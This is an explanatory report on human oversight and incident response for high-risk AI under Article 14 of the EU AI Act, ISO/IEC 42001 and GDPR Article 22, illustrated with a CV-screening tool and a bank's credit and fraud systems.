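# Human oversight and AI incident response under ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act

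## What are the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and whom do they bind?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard on how an organisation manages the AI it builds or uses. Both cover human oversight, which means people monitoring a running AI system with the ability to disregard, correct or stop it, and what an organisation does when an AI system causes harm. A company that sells or uses certain AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act, and authorities can penalise it if it does not. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and a company adopts it because it wants to or because a customer insists.

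### The AI Act as product-safety law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and its rules apply in stages. Earlier EU laws on digital technology mostly govern data or online platforms. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act is instead modelled on European product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under such law, a manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it, puts a CE mark on it, and answers to an authority if the product later turns out to be dangerous.

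The Act's requirements depend on the level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, and the lowest covers the many systems that pose little or no risk. Most of the Act's detailed requirements, including human oversight, concern high-risk AI systems, which are the level just below the banned practices.

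The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. Second, a system is normally high-risk if it is for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment, whatever technology it uses.

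### Example: a CV-screening tool

A software company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and ranks the applicants. A retailer buys the tool to fill jobs in its shops.

The software company is the **provider** because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The retailer is the **deployer** because it uses the system under its own authority and for more than private purposes. Both definitions are in Article 3 of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text with this year's changes marked. A software company in California is still a provider if it places the tool on the EU market, and the Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output inside it.

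The tool is high-risk, since recruitment is on the Annex III list. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which collects worked examples, describes a nearly identical product that produces scores or a "top 5" list, which recruiters can review or override. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. Software that only sorts the information in CVs into a searchable database is not high-risk, because this is a narrow procedural task, and the same applies to an interview scheduler. A tool that job seekers use to polish their own CVs is outside the category altogether. The examples appear to follow the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026.

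An employer's high-risk recruitment tool remains high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to the draft guidelines, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human oversight is a duty that comes with the classification.

The software company must build the tool to the Act's requirements and show that it meets them, which is called conformity assessment. The company does this assessment itself, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones can need an outside assessor. The retailer must manage the risks of using the tool, for example by telling applicants about it and assigning competent people to oversee it. This report calls such a person the overseer.

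If the retailer puts its own brand on the tool, or builds its own AI agent to sift CVs, it becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties. Substantially modifying the tool can have the same effect, though Data Protection Report considers this unlikely with off-the-shelf software that has one specific function.

The **market surveillance authority** is the national authority that supervises both companies. It enforces the rules on high-risk systems and receives reports of serious incidents. But if the software company, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose AI model on which the tool runs, the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises the software company instead, subject to some exceptions. The retailer, as an unrelated deployer, stays under its national authority, so a single faulty tool could involve two supervisors.

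### ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate attests

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023) applies to any organisation, whatever its size or type, that provides or uses products or services with AI in them. The software company and the retailer could both adopt it.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. Top management sets an AI policy and allocates responsibilities. The organisation assesses the risks of its AI and the effects its systems may have on people, decides how to treat those risks, and makes sure its staff are competent. Later it audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. Annex A lists reference measures, called controls, and the organisation adopts each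 one or justifies leaving it out. The standard shares its structure with ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a company that already works to either will recognise the layout.

ISO/IEC 42001 contains little specific guidance on how to run these processes. It leaves organisations to supplement it with other frameworks and their own experience, so two companies can both conform to it and oversee their AI quite differently.

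An organisation can follow the standard without being certified. If it wants proof to show its customers, it hires a certification body, such as BSI, Bureau Veritas or DNV, to audit it. The certificate means the auditors found that the organisation's AI management system conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 within a stated scope. It covers an organisation or part of one, never a single product. It does not certify that the CV-screening tool ranks people fairly or complies with the AI Act. The organisation chooses the scope, so a buyer should check the scope first. If the software company's certificate covers only its customer-service chatbots, it is no evidence of how the company manages the CV tool.

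In March 2026 CEN, one of the EU's recognised standards bodies, approved the ISO text without modification as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. A European standard has legal effect under the AI Act only if it is also a harmonised standard.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, but the Act does not specify what this means for a particular screen or alarm. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail.

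A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the Commission sends the request to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, and the two bodies' joint committee on AI drafts the text. Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. When the standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

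From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a **presumption of conformity**, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a market surveillance authority suspects that recruiters cannot realistically override the CV tool's rankings. If the software company has followed a cited standard on human oversight, the authority has to prove that the tool falls short. If no such standard exists, or the company has not followed it, the company has to show that the tool complies, using the wording of the Act and its own tests. Harmonised standards are voluntary too, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out, so a provider may rely on its own reading of the law instead, but without the presumption.

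Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to requirements in the Act, and a provider gets the presumption of conformity only for the requirements listed there.

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including human oversight. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed a first deadline of April 2025 and a second of August 2025. So far they have completed one standard, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that a provider must run. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. The Commission had requested it because it found that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC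 42001 did not match the Act's requirements for that system.

The other standards were still in development in October, so a provider cannot yet point to a harmonised standard on human oversight. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are drafted (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

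### When the high-risk requirements apply

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to **2 December 2027** for Annex III systems, such as the CV tool, and **2 August 2028** for AI in Annex I products. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

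The explanatory opening of the Omnibus, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, gives the reasons for the delay. Standards and guidance were late, member states were late in setting up their national authorities, and compliance would have cost companies much more than lawmakers had expected.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the requirements start to apply only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, rejected this and chose fixed dates. The oversight requirement will therefore bind the software company from 2 December 2027, whether or not a harmonised standard on human oversight exists by then.

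Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only gained time. That seems about right for human oversight, because none of the main changes Cuatrecasas lists alters the oversight requirement. The sixteen extra months for Annex III systems will help most if the missing standards are published well before the extension ends.

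Certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for this duty too. The Commission's template for the assessment is still a draft, open for comment until 15 January 2027. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter of the Act and has its own timetable.

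Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, as has a duty on providers and deployers concerning AI literacy, meaning how well their staff understand the AI they work with. The Omnibus softened that duty, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. People who oversee high-risk systems will need more understanding than this duty guarantees.

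If a provider lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk requirements apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. A system counts as placed on the market when the provider sells the first unit of that type and model. So if the software company first sells its CV tool in March 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, the retailer could buy a copy in 2029 and neither company would have to meet the high-risk requirements for it. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply. Providers tend to retrain and update AI software often, though, so whether a system stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system has not changed.

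### Where oversight meets incident response

Laws and standards cover oversight and incidents separately. In daily use, the overseer often has a central role in both, because they are frequently the first to notice a problem and are also the one who can stop the system.

Suppose the retailer has assigned one of its recruiters to oversee the CV tool. After an update, the recruiter notices that applicants with gaps in their employment history no longer appear at the top of any list, and that most of them are women returning from parental leave. The software company may not see the retailer's applicants and may have no reason to suspect a fault. The recruiter can disregard the rankings or stop using the tool, which is the first step in handling an incident. The incident may be legally "serious", since the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU-law obligations that protect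 fundamental rights.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, can weaken both oversight and incident reporting. A recruiter who has come to trust the rankings may pass the list on unchanged, so nobody corrects or reports the error, perhaps until a rejected applicant complains.

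## How do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight differ?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, no output of an AI system takes effect until a person acts on it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, outputs take effect by default, and a person monitors them and can intervene. Human-in-the-loop oversight is stricter when the person is absent, because nothing happens without them, but it may protect no better than human-on-the-loop oversight when the person is overloaded or inattentive.

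### Necessary steps and corrections

Writers on AI use "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that "human-in-the-loop" can mean someone who labels training examples or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test of whether the process would still produce a decision if the person did nothing.

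A person is in the loop if the process would not produce a decision without them. Baum and Laux call this role *constitutive* and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process would produce a decision anyway, but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call this role *corrective* and compare it to a switch.

Take two employees of a bank. A loan officer must sign each loan that a credit-scoring system recommends before the bank pays out. Without the signature there is no loan, so the officer is in the loop. In another department, a fraud-detection system blocks suspicious payments by itself, and an analyst watches the blocks as they happen and can lift any of them. The analyst is on the loop. (Fraud detection, unlike credit scoring, is not a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the analyst only illustrates the arrangement.)

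A loan officer is in the loop as long as their signature is required, even if they sign in two seconds without thinking.

A small change to the software can move someone from one role to the other. An analyst is in the loop if the system waits for their click before it blocks a payment, and on the loop if it blocks the payment after sixty seconds unless they cancel. Baum and Laux point out that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's well-known 2000 scale of automation puts these two designs one step apart, at levels 5 and 6.

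The answer also depends on which decision is in question. If the bank's system sends out refusals automatically and the officer signs only approvals, the officer is not in the loop for refusals, which are the decisions that hurt applicants. Similarly, the recruiter using the CV-screening tool chooses whom to invite, but applicants at the bottom of the ranking drop out without anyone deciding about them, unless the recruiter reads that far down. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route, which the driver can override. The car's emergency braking is too fast for the driver to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

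People on the loop can intervene at different times. The payments analyst works in real time and can still release a payment the system is blocking, which Baum and Laux call synchronous oversight. A colleague who reads the logs once a week can only change how the system treats later payments (asynchronous oversight). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which tutors review records of students' chats with an AI system and give feedback on its answers. A manager might also set limits in advance, such as the largest payment the system may block by itself, and revise them based on the results (anticipatory oversight).

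### Where the terms come from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person supplies feedback that developers use to train the model. The last two roles have little in common, which explains part of the confusion about the term.

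In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, US Air Force planners expected that people would increasingly be "on the loop", which they explained as "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The loop was the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military model of decision-making. The planners thought that by 2047 technology could cut the time for one pass through it to microseconds or less. People can't approve individual steps at that speed, so under the plan they would monitor and override instead.

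Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop. It counted an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop. It also quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer on C-RAM, a US system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. He said the operator has half a second to veto the machine, and few are willing to do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says an on-the-loop operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of intervening.

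**Human-in-command** comes from EU policy. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. In the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, Catelijne Muller, the opinion's lead author, argued that people should decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". At the bank, the board is in command when it decides whether to use automated credit scoring, for which loans, and when to withdraw it. The European Commission's page on the 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI lists in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command as approaches to oversight.

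*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a related term, "over the loop", for people who set a system's objectives and review its aggregate performance. This control works well for large volumes but reveals harm to individuals late. The bank's board can withdraw the scoring system but is unlikely to notice one wrongly scored applicant.

### When the person is absent, overloaded or inattentive

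| | Loan officer (in the loop) | Payments analyst (on the loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No loans go out, and applicants wait. | The system keeps blocking payments. Wrong blocks stand until a customer complains or the analyst returns. |
| Overloaded | A queue builds up, or the officer signs faster and reads less. | The analyst checks some of the blocks and the rest stand. |
| Inattentive | Bad loans go out with a signature on them. | Wrong blocks stand, and they may look just like blocks that the analyst checked and accepted. |

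The clearest advantage of human-in-the-loop oversight is that the system cannot act while the person is away. This may be decisive for a weapon or any irreversible action. But inaction is not always safe. If a fraud analyst had to approve each block on a payment, every fraudulent payment would go through while the analyst was away.

Overload is probably the more common problem, since companies often buy AI to get through more cases with the same staff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls in-the-loop control "strongest and slowest" but warns that it degrades into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem among users of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The agents keep asking for permission to continue, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

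Monitoring is at least as hard as taking part in each decision. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators have when they need to take over, which she called an irony of automation. Baum and Laux add that someone on the loop has to stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part in each decision. For example, an analyst who has watched five hundred correct blocks may not check the next one carefully.

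When an inattentive officer signs off on a case, the signature still suggests to managers, auditors and applicants that somebody considered it. An inattentive analyst may not create that false impression.

### Which role does Article 14 describe?

Baum and Laux argue that the oversight requirement in Article 14 of the AI Act describes an on-the-loop role. Overseeing a process means watching it run and stepping in when it goes wrong. The loan officer's signature is a step in the process, so by signing, the officer takes part in the process rather than overseeing it.

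On-the-loop oversight is also not enough by itself. Under their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, and must be in a position to do so, to reduce the risks substantially. An analyst with training, time and the authority to lift a block could meet this definition, but an officer who clicks "approve" all day without judging anything does not. They conclude that a well-implemented on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than an in-the-loop one that is only formal.

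This argument is partly convincing, but it compares a good monitor with a bad signatory. A careful officer who reads every file can stop a bad loan before the bank pays out, while even a good monitor will miss some cases or catch them late. The ordinary view that in-the-loop oversight is stricter therefore seems right where the person has the time and skill to judge each case, but it fails where the volume is too high for that. Baum and Laux make a conceptual argument and do not test the two arrangements against each other. They also state that they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms.

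Article 14(5) fits their account badly. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a police database, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That is a human-in-the-loop requirement, so mandatory sign-off can evidently be part of good oversight under the Act. A safer reading is that Article 14 requires an effective overseer, which a signature alone does not provide.

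In practice one person often has both roles. The retailer's recruiter picks candidates from the ranking and is also supposed to notice when the ranking goes wrong. Baum and Laux accept that this may be unavoidable, but they warn of automation bias and conflicts of interest. For example, a recruiter who has to fill ten vacancies by Friday has a reason not to stop the tool. Baum and Laux suggest that a second, independent person review patterns across many decisions, and that the system show where the first person's judgment differs from an independent benchmark. Reviewing patterns seems especially valuable for the CV tool, because a reviewer couldn't tell from any single CV that women returning from parental leave had disappeared from the top of the lists.

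### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

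An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, which is corrective because it follows the automated decision.

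Baum and Laux observe that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was present in the decision, whereas Article 14 depends on whether a human was an effective overseer. A bank might therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having an officer sign every refusal.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it much riskier to rely on that hope with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, it was the Court's first decision on the scope of the right in Article 22.

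SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase the data she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

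The Court did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The referring German court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in this way.

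The Court was concerned that Article 22 would otherwise be easy to circumvent. SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score, because it had not formally made a decision, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, so such scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

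In Baum and Laux's terms, a bank employee who must sign each refusal is still a gate. But the ruling can apply to the score anyway, because the deciding factor was how far the score determined the outcome. A lender has a better argument that the score is not the decision if its staff regularly depart from the score and can give their reasons.

It is less clear how far the ruling extends. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, so a case with different facts could end differently. The Court's point about circumvention also concerned three parties: the applicant, the scoring company and the lender. The CV tool resembles SCHUFA if the software company runs it and sends the rankings to the retailer, but the Court's reasoning applies less clearly if the retailer runs the tool on its own computers, because there is then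 no separate scoring company.

Article 22 may also change. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed the high-risk requirements. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the proposal would move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The digital-rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must still negotiate with Parliament. Until a new text becomes law, the present Article 22 applies, as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

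## What does Article 14 require of providers and deployers?

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It puts no direct duty on the deployer, but Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people and follow the provider's instructions. For example, a software company that supplies a CV-screening tool to a retailer must build it so that a recruiter can question, overrule and stop it. The retailer must assign a recruiter who is able and allowed to do so.

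The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus on AI. It marks no changes to Article 14, so the article's wording has not changed since 2024.

### Paragraphs 1 to 3: the design duty

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their user interfaces, so that people can "effectively" oversee them for as long as they are in use. A CV-screening tool that shows only a list of five names may fail this requirement, because even a careful recruiter would have nothing to check the list against.

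Article 14 does not define "effectively". *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties and oversight, treats the duty as requiring that a person be able to override the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on law, psychology and computer science, instead calls oversight effective if it makes harm rarer and less severe, counting any harm the human intervention causes. By that measure, a recruiter who keeps overruling good rankings on a hunch is not overseeing the tool effectively.

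Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers risks from normal use and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a manager choosing an accountant with a tool built to rank sales assistants. Oversight matters "in particular" for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, for example on data quality and accuracy. If the software company's tests show that the tool marks people down for career gaps, the company should fix the tool rather than rely on recruiters to correct every list. Some risk will remain, perhaps from unusual CVs that no test included, which the recruiter's oversight is mainly meant to address.

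Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. A tool that rejects applicants by itself needs stronger oversight than one that suggests an order for reading CVs. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software company could have the tool warn recruiters when a new version ranks past applicants very differently. It could also specify that a second recruiter should read a sample of the low-ranked CVs. The provider has to identify the measures either way, so it can't leave the retailer to work out oversight alone.

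### Paragraph 4: what the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate". Two practical guides help translate them into software. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published non-binding advice on each ability. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes 488 questions that developers of recruitment tools can ask themselves about the Act's technical requirements. The researchers worked on the questions with staff of the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and have not yet evaluated them empirically.

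**(a) Understanding and monitoring the system.** The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. For the CV tool, the software company would have to state which languages, file formats and kinds of job it tested, and how well the tool performs for different groups. The recruiter also needs to see results across many applications, because a single list reveals little. Punzi and colleagues suggest watching for sudden shifts in rankings or systematic rejection of applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds. The retailer's recruiter might have noticed the missing women much sooner with a chart comparing how applicants with career gaps fared before and after each update.

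**(b) Remaining aware of automation bias.** This ability matters most for systems that give people recommendations, as the CV tool does. AESIA recommends training and a "forced error mode", which tests how much users trust the system. The CV tool could put an invented applicant with no relevant experience near the top of a practice list and record whether the recruiter objects. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) mentions interface reminders and slower decisions, both proposed by scholars to counter racial and gender bias in US courts. It cautions that automation bias is different because psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention.

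**(c) Interpreting the output.** Suppose the tool gives an applicant a score of 82. In the process Punzi and colleagues describe, software extracts information from the CV and the job description, turns both into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, or a language model produces the score directly. An 82 may mean that the CV resembles the job description, rather than that the applicant has an 82% chance of doing the job well. The tool has to make this clear and give reasons in words a recruiter understands. One method AESIA recommends is the counterfactual, such as a note that the applicant would have ranked third with a forklift licence.

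**(d) Disregarding or reversing the output.** The recruiter must be free to decide, in any situation, not to use the tool or to overrule it. So the tool has to let them open every application (even the lowest-ranked ones), move applicants up or down, and fill a vacancy without any ranking. It also shouldn't send rejections as soon as it finishes, because a recruiter can't easily reverse a decision the applicant has already received.

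**(e) Stopping the system.** The overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system through a "stop" button or something similar. The system must stop in a safe state, in which it does no further harm. This can be difficult for an insulin pump, one of the two examples in AESIA's guide, because a patient may depend on the next dose. The CV tool is easier to stop safely. Once stopped, it should keep all applications, send no automatic messages and show the CVs in order of arrival, so that hiring can continue by hand.

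The list fits some systems better than others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that paragraph 4 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over AI agents in practice. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that people can partly oversee agents in advance. It adds that if intervening during operation is not effective enough by itself, Article 14 would also require providers to design for oversight in advance.

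### Paragraph 5: two people for remote biometric identification

Under paragraph 5, the deployer may act on a remote biometric identification only after at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule covers only "remote" identification. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude cases where someone deliberately presents themselves to a sensor at a door. A casino that compares the faces of passing visitors with a list of banned gamblers would probably be using remote identification, if data protection law allows this at all.

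The two people must check "separately", so a colleague who countersigns the first person's decision without looking at the images does not satisfy the rule. The oversight measures that the provider builds in or specifies must ensure this double check. The provider could, for instance, require two logins and hide the first person's answer until the second has answered.

Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person check only if EU or national law considers it disproportionate in that area. A false match can have the worst consequences in these areas, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value if member states use it widely. Article 26(10) would still prohibit police from taking decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a match from recorded footage.

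### Article 26: the deployer's people

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Under Article 26(1), the deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions. Under Article 26(2), it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support.

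The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support for a particular job. For the retailer, competence would include knowing how to judge an applicant for a shop job. Training would cover the tool and its known weaknesses. A recruiter has authority if they can overrule the ranking, or stop using it, without first persuading a manager. Support probably means enough time, a stand-in during holidays and someone to call when the results look strange.

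*Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for placing only minimal obligations on deployers to carry out oversight measures. The criticism is partly right, since Article 26 sets no maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. But the requirement to give overseers authority and support can have a real effect if market surveillance authorities enforce it. Those authorities may find that some companies have documented oversight but do little of it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often treat an organisation chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart shows who holds the role, but not whether that person has the skill or time for it.

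### How the instructions for use connect the two

Article 13 requires the provider to supply complete, correct and clear instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, known circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including the technical features that help people interpret the output.

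The provider's instructions can turn its design decisions into duties for the deployer. Suppose the software company decides that a second recruiter should read one in ten of the low-ranked CVs, and writes this in the manual. Article 26(1) then obliges the retailer to arrange it. If the manual leaves this out, the retailer still has to appoint competent people to oversee the tool, but they may not know where it tends to go wrong.

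A provider could abuse its ability to pass oversight measures on to the deployer by writing instructions that nobody can follow. For example, it could tell recruiters to read every CV in full before looking at the ranking, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Article 14(3) seems to rule this out, since it allows the provider to pass on only measures that are "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer".

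A more common difficulty may be that the provider itself lacks the information. Many recruitment tools now run on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's developer must give the AI Office and national authorities detailed documentation, but owes the tool's provider only a high-level subset of it. The tool's provider is still responsible for compliance. It can run some tests from outside, such as removing one item from a CV and measuring how the score changes, but anything that requires access to the model's inner workings depends on what the developer agrees to share. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to settle this in a written agreement.

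### Can a human in the process take a system out of the high-risk class?

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot avoid these requirements by having a person approve every output because, as with the CV tool, adding a person does not change the system's intended purpose.

Human involvement can still count indirectly towards an exemption from high-risk classification. Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk, meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. Under the draft, a provider may use the human role as evidence that the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already completed. Hogan Lovells's example is a tool that only checks applicants' professional accreditations against an official register. The CV-screening tool would not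 qualify, because automatically evaluating applicants' personal characteristics is profiling.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the European Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines cover only classification, and the Commission plans separate ones on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do. The European standard on oversight is also still a draft, so companies have little official help with Article 14.

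### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

The main dispute about the wording of Article 14 concerns Article 14(4)(b). It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not explicitly require overseers to resist it.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notice requirement. The software company could put a paragraph about automation bias in its manual and do nothing more. A recruiter might read the paragraph, agree with it and go on accepting every list. The explicit duty also falls only on the provider, although the deployer controls several causes of automation bias, such as workload and the working environment.

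The reply relies on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. Paragraph 4 implements paragraph 1, so awareness is a means to effective oversight, and a warning that has no effect does not fulfil the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier take this view, arguing that the requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether the measures worked, and that evidence of automation bias could serve as evidence of a breach. They also think it plausible that deployers share the duty for the causes of automation bias they control, because the training and support required by Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14.

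The wording does not fully support a duty to achieve results. Under paragraph 1, people must be *able* to oversee the system effectively, and paragraph 4 requires the provider to *enable* them to do so. If the retailer gives one recruiter four hundred CVs to process in a morning, it would be odd to fine the software company for what the recruiter misses. The drafting history doesn't settle the question either. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that called for training and safer design "to overcome such automation bias". That shows Parliament's concern, but a provider could argue that lawmakers knew the stronger word "overcome" and still chose "aware".

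The most reasonable reading is probably in between. The provider should have to show, by testing the tool with realistic users, that its design helps them notice errors. The deployer should be responsible for the conditions in which its staff work.

If results do count, an authority still has to prove that automation bias occurred, and one bad decision will rarely be enough proof. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely on experts, who could examine what overseers had been told and whether timestamps show that they approved cases too quickly to have read them.

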